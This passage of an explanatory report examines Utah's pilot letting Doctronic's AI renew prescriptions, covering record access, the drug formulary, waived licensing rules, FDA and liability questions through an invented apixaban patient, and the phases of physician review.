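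An emergency refill is a stopgap, though. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* points out that only licensed prescribers can renew a prescription, and pharmacists generally don't qualify. Doctronic's AI could renew a drug for 90 days, then renew it again. A local pharmacist may also know the customer, and can at least see whether they look ill.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes much of this, writing that the comparison is "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model", because clinicians in other settings can make up for missing records in ways that a text chat can't. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, take a blood pressure reading and prescribe a short course. Even a covering clinician in a hurry can open the chart when a request looks odd. The Office acknowledges that missing records matter most in long-term illness, and that the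 pilot automates this kind of care. A drug may no longer suit a patient whose kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed since the last visit.

### Three options for access to records

The Office set out three options:

- **Option A** would let the AI renew a drug only if Doctronic retrieved the patient's record through a recognized exchange network, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment on their first or second visit to the platform. Doctronic would start its own record for the patient after the appointment.
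- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend these steps on the first or second visit. Patients could decline and still use the AI, but Doctronic would have to record why, such as a concern about privacy or the lack of a previous doctor.
- **Option C** would leave the pilot as it was.

The Office recommended Option B because it worried that Option A would shut out the people who most need the service. It cited estimates of how many adults have no primary care provider, which range from 9.7% nationally in a federal survey to about 25% in one by KFF, a health policy research organization. Utah's 22% is toward the upper end. The surveys aren't fully comparable, because the federal one counts people with no usual place to go for care, and someone can have a usual clinic without having a doctor there.

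These figures don't show how many patients would lose access under Option A, because people with no doctor could still take the free appointment. Option A would exclude only people who turned down the appointment and either had no retrievable record or refused to share it. Some people would turn down the appointment, particularly if they came to Doctronic to avoid talking to a doctor, but there is no reason to think they make up close to 22% of adults.

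However, the appointment would be a poor substitute for a record. A telehealth physician meeting a patient for the first time gets much the same information from the patient as the AI does. The physician can order a kidney test but, without the record, can't compare the result with last year's. Option A is therefore both less safe and less restrictive than it sounds.

The Office preferred Option B because it thought that the formulary already left out the drugs for which records matter most, that patients would be about as well protected as in several ordinary channels, and that the pilot would produce valuable data. It added that a physician was reviewing every renewal in Phase One.

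That last safeguard is temporary, and the physician works largely from the information the AI has gathered. In the first five months, reviewing physicians wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before accepting 9% of the AI's recommendations. This suggests that missing records matter for the drugs on Doctronic's list.

The data would also be less informative than the Office implies. Patients' reasons for declining would show Utah what keeps them from sharing their records, but not whether the AI makes worse decisions without those records. Doctronic could test this with patients who do share their records, by having the AI decide once before reading the record and once after.

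### What is on the formulary

The Office's case for Option B therefore depends heavily on the choice of drugs. The formulary attached to the contract has 192 entries, which Doctronic sorted into nine classes.

| Class | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation and pain | 50 | Ibuprofen, albuterol inhalers, prednisone |
| Cardiovascular | 42 | Lisinopril, atorvastatin, furosemide |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | Omeprazole, vitamin B12, laxatives |
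| Mental and brain health | 21 | Sertraline, donepezil, rizatriptan |
| Women's health | 15 | Contraceptives, estradiol |
| Metabolic | 12 | Metformin, levothyroxine, allopurinol |
| Eye | 8 | Latanoprost, timolol |
| Men's health | 7 | Tamsulosin, sildenafil |
| Blood clotting | 5 | Apixaban, clopidogrel, aspirin |

Doctronic labels some drugs oddly. It files allergy tablets under inflammation and pain, and overactive bladder drugs under women's health, although men take them too.

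Many of the entries are vitamins, antihistamines and other products sold without a prescription. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, considers most of the drugs low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. The State of Utah lists her as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group. The Office also had several Utah-licensed physicians and pharmacists review the formulary before launch, and removed the additional drugs they thought were too risky.

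### Drugs that need laboratory tests

The Office wrote in its memorandum, citing the agreement with Doctronic, that the formulary "explicitly excludes" controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. But the agreement, as published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, explicitly rules out only controlled substances. The other exclusions have to be inferred from the drugs on the formulary.

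The list has no antibiotics and no insulin. The claim about laboratory monitoring is wrong on any ordinary reading, because many of the listed drugs call for periodic blood tests:

- Doctors usually test thyroid hormone levels about once a year in patients who take levothyroxine, since too much can disturb the heartbeat and thin the bones.
- Patients on metformin need regular kidney tests.
- Furosemide, which makes the body shed water, can lower potassium and strain the kidneys.
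- The dose of apixaban depends partly on kidney function.

Of the 42 cardiovascular entries, 19 contain a diuretic like furosemide or a drug that acts on the same hormone system as lisinopril. Doctors commonly monitor potassium and kidney function in patients taking either kind.

The Office may have meant drugs that need frequent tests to keep the dose within a narrow safe range, such as warfarin, lithium and methotrexate. Leaving these off the list does make the pilot safer. But the Office used metformin as an example when it explained why health records matter, and later argued that the formulary already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. Doctronic's AI also has to ask whether patients have had the appropriate laboratory tests, which suggests that some drugs on the list require them.

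Other formulary entries seem unsuited to a service for long-term medication. Ketorolac is a strong painkiller whose US label limits treatment to five days because of the risk of bleeding and kidney damage, but the AI can't authorize a renewal shorter than 30 days. The label for metoclopramide, a nausea drug, warns against taking it for more than 12 weeks because it can cause lasting involuntary movements. A single 90-day renewal would exceed that limit. The formulary also lists contraception as a use for medroxyprogesterone, which American patients receive by injection for that purpose. Doctronic's drug database or its physicians may well stop such requests, but the formulary allows the AI to consider them.

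### Proposed rules for riskier drugs

Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards had publicly questioned several drugs on the list. After consulting clinical experts, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that Doctronic document new safeguards for those drugs.

It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the formulary. The Office did not explain the medical reason, but doctors have been wary of the drug for decades. In a large trial in the 1980s, patients who had survived a heart attack were more likely to die on flecainide than on a placebo, because flecainide can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The drug may become unsafe for someone who has developed heart disease since the original prescription, and that change might show up only on a heart tracing or scan.

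The Office would also have removed "the antiarrhythmic class more broadly", but it did not define the class. Standard classifications of heart rhythm drugs include beta blockers such as metoprolol, a very common blood pressure treatment. Taken literally, this would remove much more than the Office probably intended.

Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel prevent clots and so make bleeding more likely. Before each renewal, the AI would ask about:

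- signs of bleeding, such as unusual bruises, black stools, or blood in the urine;
- symptoms that could mean bleeding in the skull;
- any recent start of aspirin, ibuprofen or similar painkillers;
- recent or planned surgery and other invasive procedures.

A "yes" to any question would send the request to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days. The patient would have to see a physician around day 90 to check kidney function and whether the drug was still needed, and a physician would then review the case twice a year. Doctronic would need current lab results on file before releasing the drug.

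The Office wanted to stop the AI from renewing short courses of steroids, such as prednisone and methylprednisolone, that patients taper off over days or weeks. Doctors prescribe these courses for flare-ups, such as a bad spell of asthma. A patient who wants another course needs a new assessment, because the disease may be out of control or the patient may have a different illness. People who take prednisone long term would see a physician by day 60 and every three months after that. Long-term use can raise blood sugar, weaken bones and suppress the body's own production of steroid hormones, which makes stopping suddenly dangerous.

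Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, can lower sodium and potassium. Low potassium can disturb the heartbeat, and low sodium can cause confusion and falls, especially in older people. The Office proposed requiring a basic blood panel within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at day 90.

These precautions are sensible but cover the formulary unevenly. Ticagrelor, which works much like clopidogrel and also causes bleeding, is on the formulary but not covered by the bleeding rules. Hydrochlorothiazide, a close relative of chlorthalidone, has no blood test rule, and neither does furosemide. The Office seems to have dealt with the drugs that board members complained about without checking the whole list for others with the same risks.

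The rules would still make an earlier promise more specific. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board that a physician must evaluate patients "at regular intervals". The contract sets no dates and leaves the timing to the accepted standard of care for each drug.

They would also make Option B stricter than it looks. A patient who declined to share a health record could still renew an allergy tablet, but could renew apixaban only if Doctronic had the laboratory results from another source. Requiring records only for the drugs that need them is better than Option A or Option B alone, provided the state picks the right drugs.

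### An invented patient on apixaban

A hypothetical 81-year-old man in Vernal, in eastern Utah, weighs 75 kilograms. He takes 5 milligrams of apixaban twice a day to lower his risk of a stroke from atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Surescripts shows that he has collected the tablets on time every month and has no newer prescription.

In June, a blood test showed that his creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, had risen from 1.2 to 1.6 milligrams per deciliter. The US label for apixaban recommends half his dose for patients with atrial fibrillation who meet two of three conditions, which are being at least 80, weighing 60 kilograms or less, and having a creatinine of at least 1.5. He now meets two. His clinic has not yet acted on the result, and he doesn't know about it.

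He tells the AI, truthfully, that he feels well and had his kidneys tested in June. Based on that information, the AI might recommend renewing a dose twice what the label advises. The new bleeding questions wouldn't help, because he would answer "no" to all of them. The laboratory requirement would help if Doctronic had the June result and the AI applied the dosing rule to it. The AI would then have to escalate the request, because it can't change a dose.

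Now suppose his creatinine is still 1.2, but he started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee last week. He bought it at a supermarket, so it appears in neither Surescripts nor his clinic's file. The combination raises his risk of bleeding, and the AI's question would catch it.

Safeguards can also cause harm by delaying treatment. If the man has two days of tablets left and Doctronic can't get his laboratory results for a week, he could spend five days without protection against a stroke. Apixaban wears off quickly, and its label warns that stopping early is dangerous. The Office's proposal makes no exception for this. His pharmacist could dispense an emergency refill under Utah's existing rule, which would give a physician time to find the result and correct the dose if necessary.

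### Which recommendations did Utah adopt?

The state appears to have adopted at least some of the memorandum, although the evidence is thin. Its undated slides for the medical board list "improved EHR and continuity of care requirements" among the pilot's enhancements (EHR stands for electronic health record). The state also reports that one drug has left the formulary and that it has clarified the process for "certain drugs". The same list includes changes to Doctronic's terms and conditions, which the Office had also requested.

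The drug is very probably flecainide, the only one the Office had named as a proposed removal. Fierce Healthcare later reported 191 drugs, one fewer than in the contract, which fits this explanation but could also be a miscount. The improved record requirement is probably Option B or something close to it, though the wording would also fit a stricter rule. Because the state doesn't name the "certain drugs", a patient on apixaban can't tell from the slides whether the AI must ask the bleeding questions or whether Doctronic needs laboratory results before it renews the prescription.

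The choice between the options may come up again if the formulary grows. Doctronic hopes to add drugs including diabetes treatments and GLP-1s, such as the injectable weight-loss drug semaglutide, Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare. Mello has warned about this kind of gradual expansion, in which approving one use of AI soon leads to a much larger role than anyone planned. The Office judged that mandatory access to records would add little safety because the list was narrow, and each riskier drug added would weaken that argument.

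## What law was set aside, and who is liable for a mistake?

Utah allows only licensed people to practise medicine, so software normally can't renew prescriptions. The state's contract with Doctronic suspends enforcement of some licensing rules but leaves most other law in place, including a patient's right to sue. Utah can't waive federal law, and several legal scholars question whether the pilot complies with it.

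### The 2024 law behind the pilot

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), better known as SB 149, created the Office and allowed it to temporarily relax rules for companies testing AI. The act also made companies liable when their use of AI breaks consumer protection law and they have not properly disclosed that use.

To get a regulatory mitigation agreement, a company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test responsibly, a plan to monitor the risks, and suitable limits on the test's size and length. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), which SB 149 created, also requires the company to show potential consumer benefits that "may outweigh" the risks. This is a much lower bar than the one for drug makers, who need substantial evidence that a drug works before selling it.

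The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes four steps for vetting a clinical proposal. Its staff first examine the product and the rules the company wants relaxed. Independent clinicians and an advisory network then assess the risks to patients, and the medical board's AI working group gives its views. Finally, the company revises its proposal, often several times. Doctronic can't have gone through all four steps, because the working group did not exist when the company signed.

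Once a pilot is running, the Office must audit it regularly. Doctronic must send a monthly report and disclose complaints and any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", though it may not hear about every case. Within 30 days of the agreement's end, the company must also report any lawsuits that resulted from the pilot.

Either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic then loses its protection. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the Office can ask for a plan to fix the problem and void the agreement if the plan is inadequate.

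The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May, loosened parts of the law. The amendments allow two 12-month extensions instead of one, so a pilot can last three years. They also deleted a reference to restitution from the definition of regulatory mitigation. Under the 2024 wording, an agreement could specify when a company had to compensate users. Doctronic signed under that wording, but its contract has no such term, so an injured patient who wants compensation has to negotiate a settlement or sue.

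Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. The Office calls any continuation "a decision this office has to make" and does not say in its FAQ whether it granted an extension. Without an extension, the licensing division's promise no longer covers new AI renewals.

### What Utah agreed not to enforce

The promises are in Schedule A of the contract that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published. It allows the AI to authorize renewals to pharmacists licensed in Utah, and then adjusts the ordinary rules:

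| Ordinary rule | What the contract changes |
|---|---|
| Only licensed people may practise medicine | The licensing division will not act against Doctronic for letting the AI authorize renewals |
| A telehealth provider must establish a relationship with the patient, take a clinical history, and not prescribe solely on the patient's own account | The AI complies if it follows the workflow in Doctronic's proposal |
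| A telehealth provider must know where to refer patients | The AI complies if it follows the escalation rules |
| A telehealth provider must keep medical records and make them available to patients | The AI does not have to do this |
| A telehealth provider's license must be active and in good standing | This does not apply to the AI |
| The state can discipline clinicians for unprofessional conduct | The licensing division will not discipline a clinician solely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal |

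These promises hold only while Doctronic follows the contract, and they cover only renewals. If a Doctronic physician prescribes carelessly in a $39 video visit, the licensing division can act as usual.

The protection for named prescribers is also narrow. It covers clinicians only if they rely on the AI, do nothing for the renewal except serve as its named prescriber, and have no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. A Phase One reviewer seems to do more than that, because they read the file and make a decision. The clause fits the later phases better, when the AI could send a renewal before any physician had seen it.

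It could also create a bad incentive. Pharmacists are supposed to contact a Doctronic physician when a renewal worries them, but a pharmacist is a health care provider. Under a literal reading, a named prescriber who takes the call loses protection that a colleague who avoids it would keep. The state probably did not intend this, and the licensing division could fix it by adding an exception for pharmacists' questions.

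The licensing division has promised not to enforce some licensing standards for responsible clinicians against named prescribers. The standards themselves have not changed, and the Office describes them in its FAQ as "untouched", but the division might not act on a patient's complaint about one of these physicians.

### What the contract leaves in place

Doctronic must still follow every federal, state and local law that the contract does not expressly waive. Privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws still apply in full. The company must also obtain any federal permission it needs, but Utah has not taken a position on whether it needs any.

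The contract preserves the legal remedies of anyone the AI harms. Only the licensing division gave up its powers, so other state agencies can still act. The telehealth exceptions don't cover the rule that holds telehealth providers to the same standards of practice as clinicians in traditional settings. A patient's lawyer could cite that rule to argue that Doctronic agreed to have its AI meet a doctor's standard.

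### Is the software a medical device?

Federal law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Software can qualify, and its maker may then need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the reasons for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software.

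Doctronic's AI fits that exemption poorly because it interviews patients itself and, in the later phases, would act before any professional had seen its reasoning. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that the AI is a device under the FDA's own guidance.

Law professors Sara Gerke of the University of Illinois and Glenn Cohen of Harvard examined the pilot in the New England Journal of Medicine with the oncologist Ravi Parikh. They accept that autonomous renewal may help patients "in narrowly defined clinical contexts", according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. But they worry about drugs whose doses need frequent adjustment and patients whose condition can change quickly. They also question whether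 Doctronic should have sought FDA authorization before the launch.

Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, has also said that AI renewal may fall under the practice of medicine, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

The weakness in this reply is that federal and state rules often apply to the same treatment. The FDA regulates a pacemaker, and the state licenses the surgeon who implants it. Similarly, the software could still be a device even if its work is called medicine.

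### Does federal law require a human prescriber?

The practice-of-medicine argument creates a second problem for Doctronic. Federal law allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". If a pharmacy dispenses a drug without such an order, the law treats the drug as misbranded, which can bring civil or criminal penalties. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen ask whether this rule covers AI prescribing.

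Utah has promised not to punish Doctronic for using the AI without a license, but it has not licensed the AI. The Office says its agreements do not license AI companies to practise a profession.

The Office gives a better answer when it says the physician is the prescriber. According to its FAQ, a licensed physician signs every renewal, either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the AI. This is convincing in Phase One, because a physician approves each request. Later, it would depend on whether writing a protocol counts as prescribing for a patient the physician has never heard of. Clinics already let nurses and pharmacists renew drugs under protocols, but those staff have their own licenses.

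Bressman points to a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval. The bill was still in committee when he wrote in April, and he takes it as a sign that the law is at least unsettled. The bill is only weak evidence that AI prescribing is illegal now, since legislators sometimes propose bills to clarify what the law already allows.

The law firm Quarles asks in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* whether a pharmacy in another state could treat a Utah AI renewal as valid if that state had not recognized AI prescribers. For example, a Nevada pharmacist might not accept a renewal from someone from Cedar City who ran out of tablets while visiting Las Vegas.

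### What the FDA has signalled

The FDA has not ruled on Doctronic. An agency spokesperson told the Associated Press in July that the FDA had not authorized any AI chatbot but was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The report described the agency's approach as hands-off, at least under the current administration. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," Oskowitz said.

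The FDA's inaction makes enforcement unlikely for now but doesn't settle what the law requires. Under a later administration, the agency could decide that the renewals Doctronic had built its business on were unlawful.

By not going through the FDA, Doctronic may also have given up a legal defense. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the agency's most rigorous form of device approval blocks many state-law lawsuits over a device's safety. Doctronic doesn't have that approval, so it can't use this defense against an injured patient.

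Bressman thinks the FDA's device rules are a poor fit for generative AI. They work best for narrow tools, such as software that reads one kind of scan, while a language model can do many of a clinician's jobs. Bressman would prefer to license AI much as states license doctors, with common competence tests before it treats anyone and monitoring afterwards. The tests would have to cover failures that a medical exam can miss, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily with the patient. This approach needs a national body to set the standards, and it is unclear whether the FDA wants that role.

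*The First AI Drug Prescriber*, by Daniel Aaron and Christopher Robertson (JAMA, 2026), examines the FDA's role. Aaron, the Utah law professor who wanted the state to suspend the pilot, told the Associated Press that companies may gain in the short term by letting technology "go beyond the evidence", but risk losing the public's trust.

### A patient harmed after a physician's review

The invented 81-year-old in Vernal shows how these rules might work after an injury. His June blood test means he should be taking half his current dose of apixaban, but he doesn't know this. Suppose the AI recommends a 90-day renewal at the full dose, a Doctronic physician approves it, and six weeks later the man is hospitalized with a bleeding stomach.

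To win a malpractice case, a patient would have to prove that someone owed them a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonably careful professional would have done, and caused their injury.

**The reviewing physician** is the obvious person to sue. The physician approved the prescription and could have asked for the June result first. An expert witness might testify that no careful doctor renews apixaban for an 81-year-old without knowing his kidney function, and the defense would answer that busy clinics do this every day.

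The physician may also benefit from agreeing with the AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged a physician less liable when the physician provided standard care and when the physician accepted the AI's advice. The cases were hypothetical and concerned precision medicine, so the results may not apply to renewals. If they do, reviewers have a legal reason to agree with the AI, in addition to any automation bias.

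Causation could be the hardest part to prove, because apixaban sometimes causes bleeding at the correct dose too. Suppose, using invented figures, that 3 in 100 patients like him would have a serious bleed within a year on the lower dose and 5 in 100 on the higher one. The extra dose would then account for 2 of every 5 bleeds among patients on the higher dose, or 40%. A civil court asks whether the mistake more likely than not caused the injury, so he could lose even if the renewal was careless. Statistics alone would meet that standard only if the higher dose more than doubled the risk, though a very high level of the drug in his blood at the hospital would help his case.

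Doctronic would usually have to pay for the negligence of a physician it employs. The contract also lets it use contractors, and courts are less likely to hold companies responsible for contractors' negligence. The man could also sue the company over its own conduct, because the AI asked whether he had had his kidneys tested but didn't obtain the result. Or he could argue that the software was a defective product, in which case he might not have to prove carelessness. American courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product. Mello, the Stanford health law professor, said it is unclear whether the company behind the AI would share the signing doctor's responsibility, according to Stanford Law School. Courts have not decided, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

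His usual clinic received the June result and did nothing about it. Under Utah law, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury set his losses at $300,000 and assigned 50% of the fault to the clinic, 30% to the reviewing physician and 20% to Doctronic, the clinic would owe $150,000, the physician $90,000 and Doctronic $60,000. Doctronic would probably have to cover the physician's share too if it employed the physician.

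**The pharmacist** had no laboratory results and received a prescription for a common dose that the man had taken for months, so filling it would be hard to call careless. The case for carelessness would be stronger if the pharmacist had also sold him ibuprofen that day without warning him. Schedule A offers pharmacists no protection from discipline, although they fill the renewals it authorizes.

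**The state** is the least likely to be held liable. Under Utah law, it is not responsible for losses from a company's participation in a pilot. Doctronic also agreed to hold the Office and the licensing division harmless, so it would bear the cost if someone sued them anyway.

### The same patient without a physician's review

Suppose the pilot has reached the stage where the AI sends the renewal by itself. A physician's name is still on the prescription, but that physician may never have seen the man's file. The licensing division has promised not to discipline a physician merely for being named. The man could still sue, since the promise doesn't affect his remedies, but it would be difficult to show that a physician who never saw the request was careless with it.

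His lawyer would have to look for an earlier mistake, such as a protocol that let the AI renew apixaban without a recent kidney result. In Phase Two, a physician must also review each renewal afterwards. If that physician noticed the problem the next day and did not contact him, that failure would be a much clearer ground for a claim.

More of the case would therefore be against Doctronic, which could no longer argue that its AI only made a recommendation and a doctor decided. But the usual rule that employers are liable for their employees' negligence does not obviously extend to software, so the man would need to show that Doctronic designed, tested or monitored the AI carelessly, or that the software was defective.

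He would also need to know what the AI asked him. The contract exempts the AI from the duty to give patients their medical records but requires Doctronic to log each decision point. His lawyer could demand those logs in a lawsuit, and federal privacy law may give him a right to some of the information sooner.

Removing the physician could complicate claims against the drug's maker too. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn about a drug by warning the prescriber, who then advises the patient. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) argues that the doctrine works differently when an AI advises patients directly than when it assists a clinician. In the Vernal case, the label includes a warning about kidney function, but no physician would have considered it for this patient.

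They also think ordinary malpractice law may require clinicians to ask patients whether an AI has given them prescribing advice. Doctronic doesn't alert the man's usual doctor, so asking the man might be the doctor's only way to learn about the renewal before the bleeding starts.

### Doctronic's terms of service

Patients also had to accept terms of service meant to rule out most of these claims. The terms stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that using its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship. The company disclaimed responsibility for harm from delayed care or from misunderstanding the AI's responses. If a patient had a valid claim anyway, the terms capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

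The cap would be $200 for almost everyone. At the original price of $4, a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise it. Renewals are now free, so only someone who paid for at least six video visits in that time would have a higher cap. The man in Vernal could have claimed $200 for a hospital stay.

In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed that the company:

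- remove the malpractice clause without replacing it;
- stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for renewals;
- exempt claims about renewals from the damages cap;
- make comparable changes to three other sections of the terms.

Doctronic appears to have changed at least some of its terms. The state's later slides for the medical board list revised terms among the improvements to the pilot, and the Office now states that its contracts prohibit companies from "broadly disclaiming" liability for medical harm. The original contract had no such prohibition. The word "broadly" may still allow narrower limits, and neither the slides nor the FAQ mentions whether the $200 cap was removed.

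American courts often refuse to enforce agreements that excuse negligent medical care, so the old terms might have been unenforceable, but they could still have discouraged people from calling a lawyer. The terms changed months after the launch, so someone injured by an early renewal might have to dispute which version applied.

### Insurance for the AI's mistakes

The right to sue does little for patients if the company can't pay damages. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Stanford Law School. An ordinary malpractice policy might not be enough, because an insurer could argue that it covers a physician's mistakes but not a decision that software made alone.

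The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires companies either to carry insurance that covers AI-related claims or to self-insure by paying claims from their own funds. Self-insurance is riskier for patients, because a young company could run out of money just when a fault in its software has harmed many people at once. One bad rule about kidney function could affect everyone on apixaban, while a careless physician harms only their own patients.

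Doctronic's October 2025 contract contains no insurance clause, although it lets the Office require further safeguards. The FAQ doesn't specify how much insurance a company needs.

### Mello on accountability and wider use

Mello's article in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, appeared in March, before the state released any results. She considers the pilot worth "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", because renewals are hard to get and cuts to public health coverage will make visits harder to afford. Doctors who renew by email do the work unpaid.

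She credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including the early physician review and the limits on using patients' data. Her main concerns are the thin evidence before the launch, the lack of a plan for independent evaluation, and the disclaimers in Doctronic's terms. She also points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, which gives them a chance to offer preventive care. For example, a patient who renews blood pressure tablets without a visit might miss a cancer screening, and nobody would record that as an error by the AI.

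Utah has since acted on some of her concerns by publishing results, arranging outside evaluation and challenging the terms of service. It has done less about the lost visits, although the limit on repeat renewals means patients must eventually see a clinician.

Mello also warned that the pilot could lead to wider use of autonomous AI in medicine, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If it did, she wrote, it would matter that someone was firmly in control.

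The Office has since approved renewal pilots by two more companies, Legion Health and August AI. It has also authorized Nolla Health's AI to diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams and gels, which goes beyond renewing a treatment a doctor already chose. But each company needed its own agreement, and the Office says it applies closer scrutiny and strict limits to pilots that start new treatment.

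Changes to an existing pilot may get less attention. The Office's director can amend Doctronic's proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division, and the contract does not require a new review by outside clinicians or the medical board. Schedule A protects renewals as the proposal describes them, so an amendment that gives the AI a larger role in renewals could expand what the state has agreed not to enforce.

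## When would physicians stop checking every renewal?

Doctronic's contract already provides for the largest expansion of the AI's role, without an amendment. In the first phase, physicians approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second they review each one afterwards, and in the third they review only a sample. The state has since changed the rule for leaving the first phase, and it has set stricter tests for some later pilots than for Doctronic's.

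### The three phases in the contract

The contract that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published sets out the physicians' role in each phase and the performance benchmarks that Doctronic must report.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes out | Share of eligible requests the AI approves; agreement rate; share of renewals that reach the pharmacy's system |
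| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | All of the above, plus patient satisfaction and the time from request to pharmacy |

In Phases One and Two, the physicians must also assess how well the AI took the medication history, screened for drug interactions and asked about symptoms. In Phase Three, Doctronic must analyze escalated cases every quarter and review clinical outcomes once a year.

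The contract does not set a pass mark for any benchmark. It requires "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether an agreement rate of 80%, or even 99%, would pass. None of the benchmarks measures harm to patients. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but the contract does not specify how many incidents would stop the pilot from advancing.

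Some of the benchmarks are also hard to interpret. If pharmacists rarely send a renewal back, the AI may be making good decisions, or the pharmacists may not have noticed the AI label.

### What a later review would miss

In Phase Two, a physician can still find a mistake but may be too late to stop it. If each of the 1,000 patients made one request, and the AI and physicians behaved as they did in the first five months, the AI would send about 720 renewals and physicians would later question about 65 of them. Most of those would probably be harmless, since second physicians accepted most of the disputed renewals in the early results. For the rest, someone would have to reach the patient, who might already be taking the tablets. The contract sets no deadline for the review, so it could happen the next morning or several weeks later.

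Phase Three would leave most mistakes unexamined. If the AI sent 1,000 renewals a month and physicians would have questioned 9% of them, a sample of 5–10% would include only about 5 to 9 of those 90 doubtful cases. A fault that affected 1 renewal in 500 could go unnoticed for much longer. It would occur about twice a month, and a random 5% sample would have a 10% chance of including a case in any one month and a 71% chance over a year. The reviewer would still have to recognize the problem.

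Doctronic could improve those odds without more physician time by reviewing most blood thinner renewals and very few allergy tablet renewals. The contract calls for "structured" sampling but includes no method for choosing the cases.

### The new rule for leaving Phase One

Press accounts of the phases vary. HLTH (2026), a health industry outlet, reported in January that a clinician would review the first 250 renewals, with 10% sampling and then random audits to follow. Its description omits the contract's second phase, in which physicians review every decision for 1,000 patients. HLTH may have merged the second and third phases.

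MedBound Times reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. That doesn't match the contract, but it is close to the current rule. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that the condition for entering Phase Two used to be 250 prescriptions in total, but now each "medication group" enters separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The Office does not say when it made the change.

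The Office also describes the old threshold as a number of prescriptions, while the contract sets it as a number of patients. The difference could be large, because many people return to renew a second drug. If 125 patients each renewed two drugs, they would reach 250 prescriptions but only half of the 250 patients the contract requires.

The new rule is safer than either version of the old one, because good results with blood pressure tablets no longer allow the AI to renew blood thinners unsupervised. The Office does not define the groups in its FAQ. If they are the nine classes on the formulary, physicians would have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before every group could move on. If blood thinners made up 2% of renewals, Doctronic would need about 12,500 renewals overall to reach 250 in that group.

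Drugs could therefore be in different phases at the same time. The hypothetical woman in Cedar City might get her lisinopril without a physician seeing the request first, while the man in Vernal still waited for a physician to approve his apixaban.

However, a class can contain drugs with very different risks. The formulary lists both the allergy tablet cetirizine and the steroid prednisone under inflammation and pain. After 250 cetirizine renewals, prednisone could enter Phase Two even if no physician had reviewed a prednisone renewal. The Office could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of reviews for each riskier drug.

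The Office also confirms that it removed flecainide and butalbital from the formulary. Butalbital, an ingredient in some headache tablets, is a barbiturate and can be habit-forming, so it was an odd choice for a pilot that Doctronic had said would focus on drugs with low potential for abuse.

### Who decides on the next phase?

The Office must approve the move from Phase One to Phase Two. According to its FAQ, a company advances only after it meets the benchmarks in its agreement. The Office says a clinical pilot ordinarily has to reach "a numeric agreement rate" before it advances.

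Doctronic's published contract sets no numerical standard for the company to meet. The Office may have agreed on one with the company later, but it says it publishes such standards. Under the contract, Phase Three simply follows the 1,000 patients of Phase Two, and the FAQ does not explain who would approve the move.

Some discretion could be useful because it would let the Office keep Doctronic from advancing at 95% agreement if the remaining disagreements involved dangerous mistakes. But the Office could also let the company advance at 91%, and critics would have no published standard with which to challenge that decision. The medical board would receive the benchmarking results but would have no vote.

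### Is the pilot still running?

After seven months, the pilot was still in Phase One. The contract's twelve-month term ended on or about 24 October 2026. Doctronic had until late September to request an extension, and the Office had to decide before the term ended.

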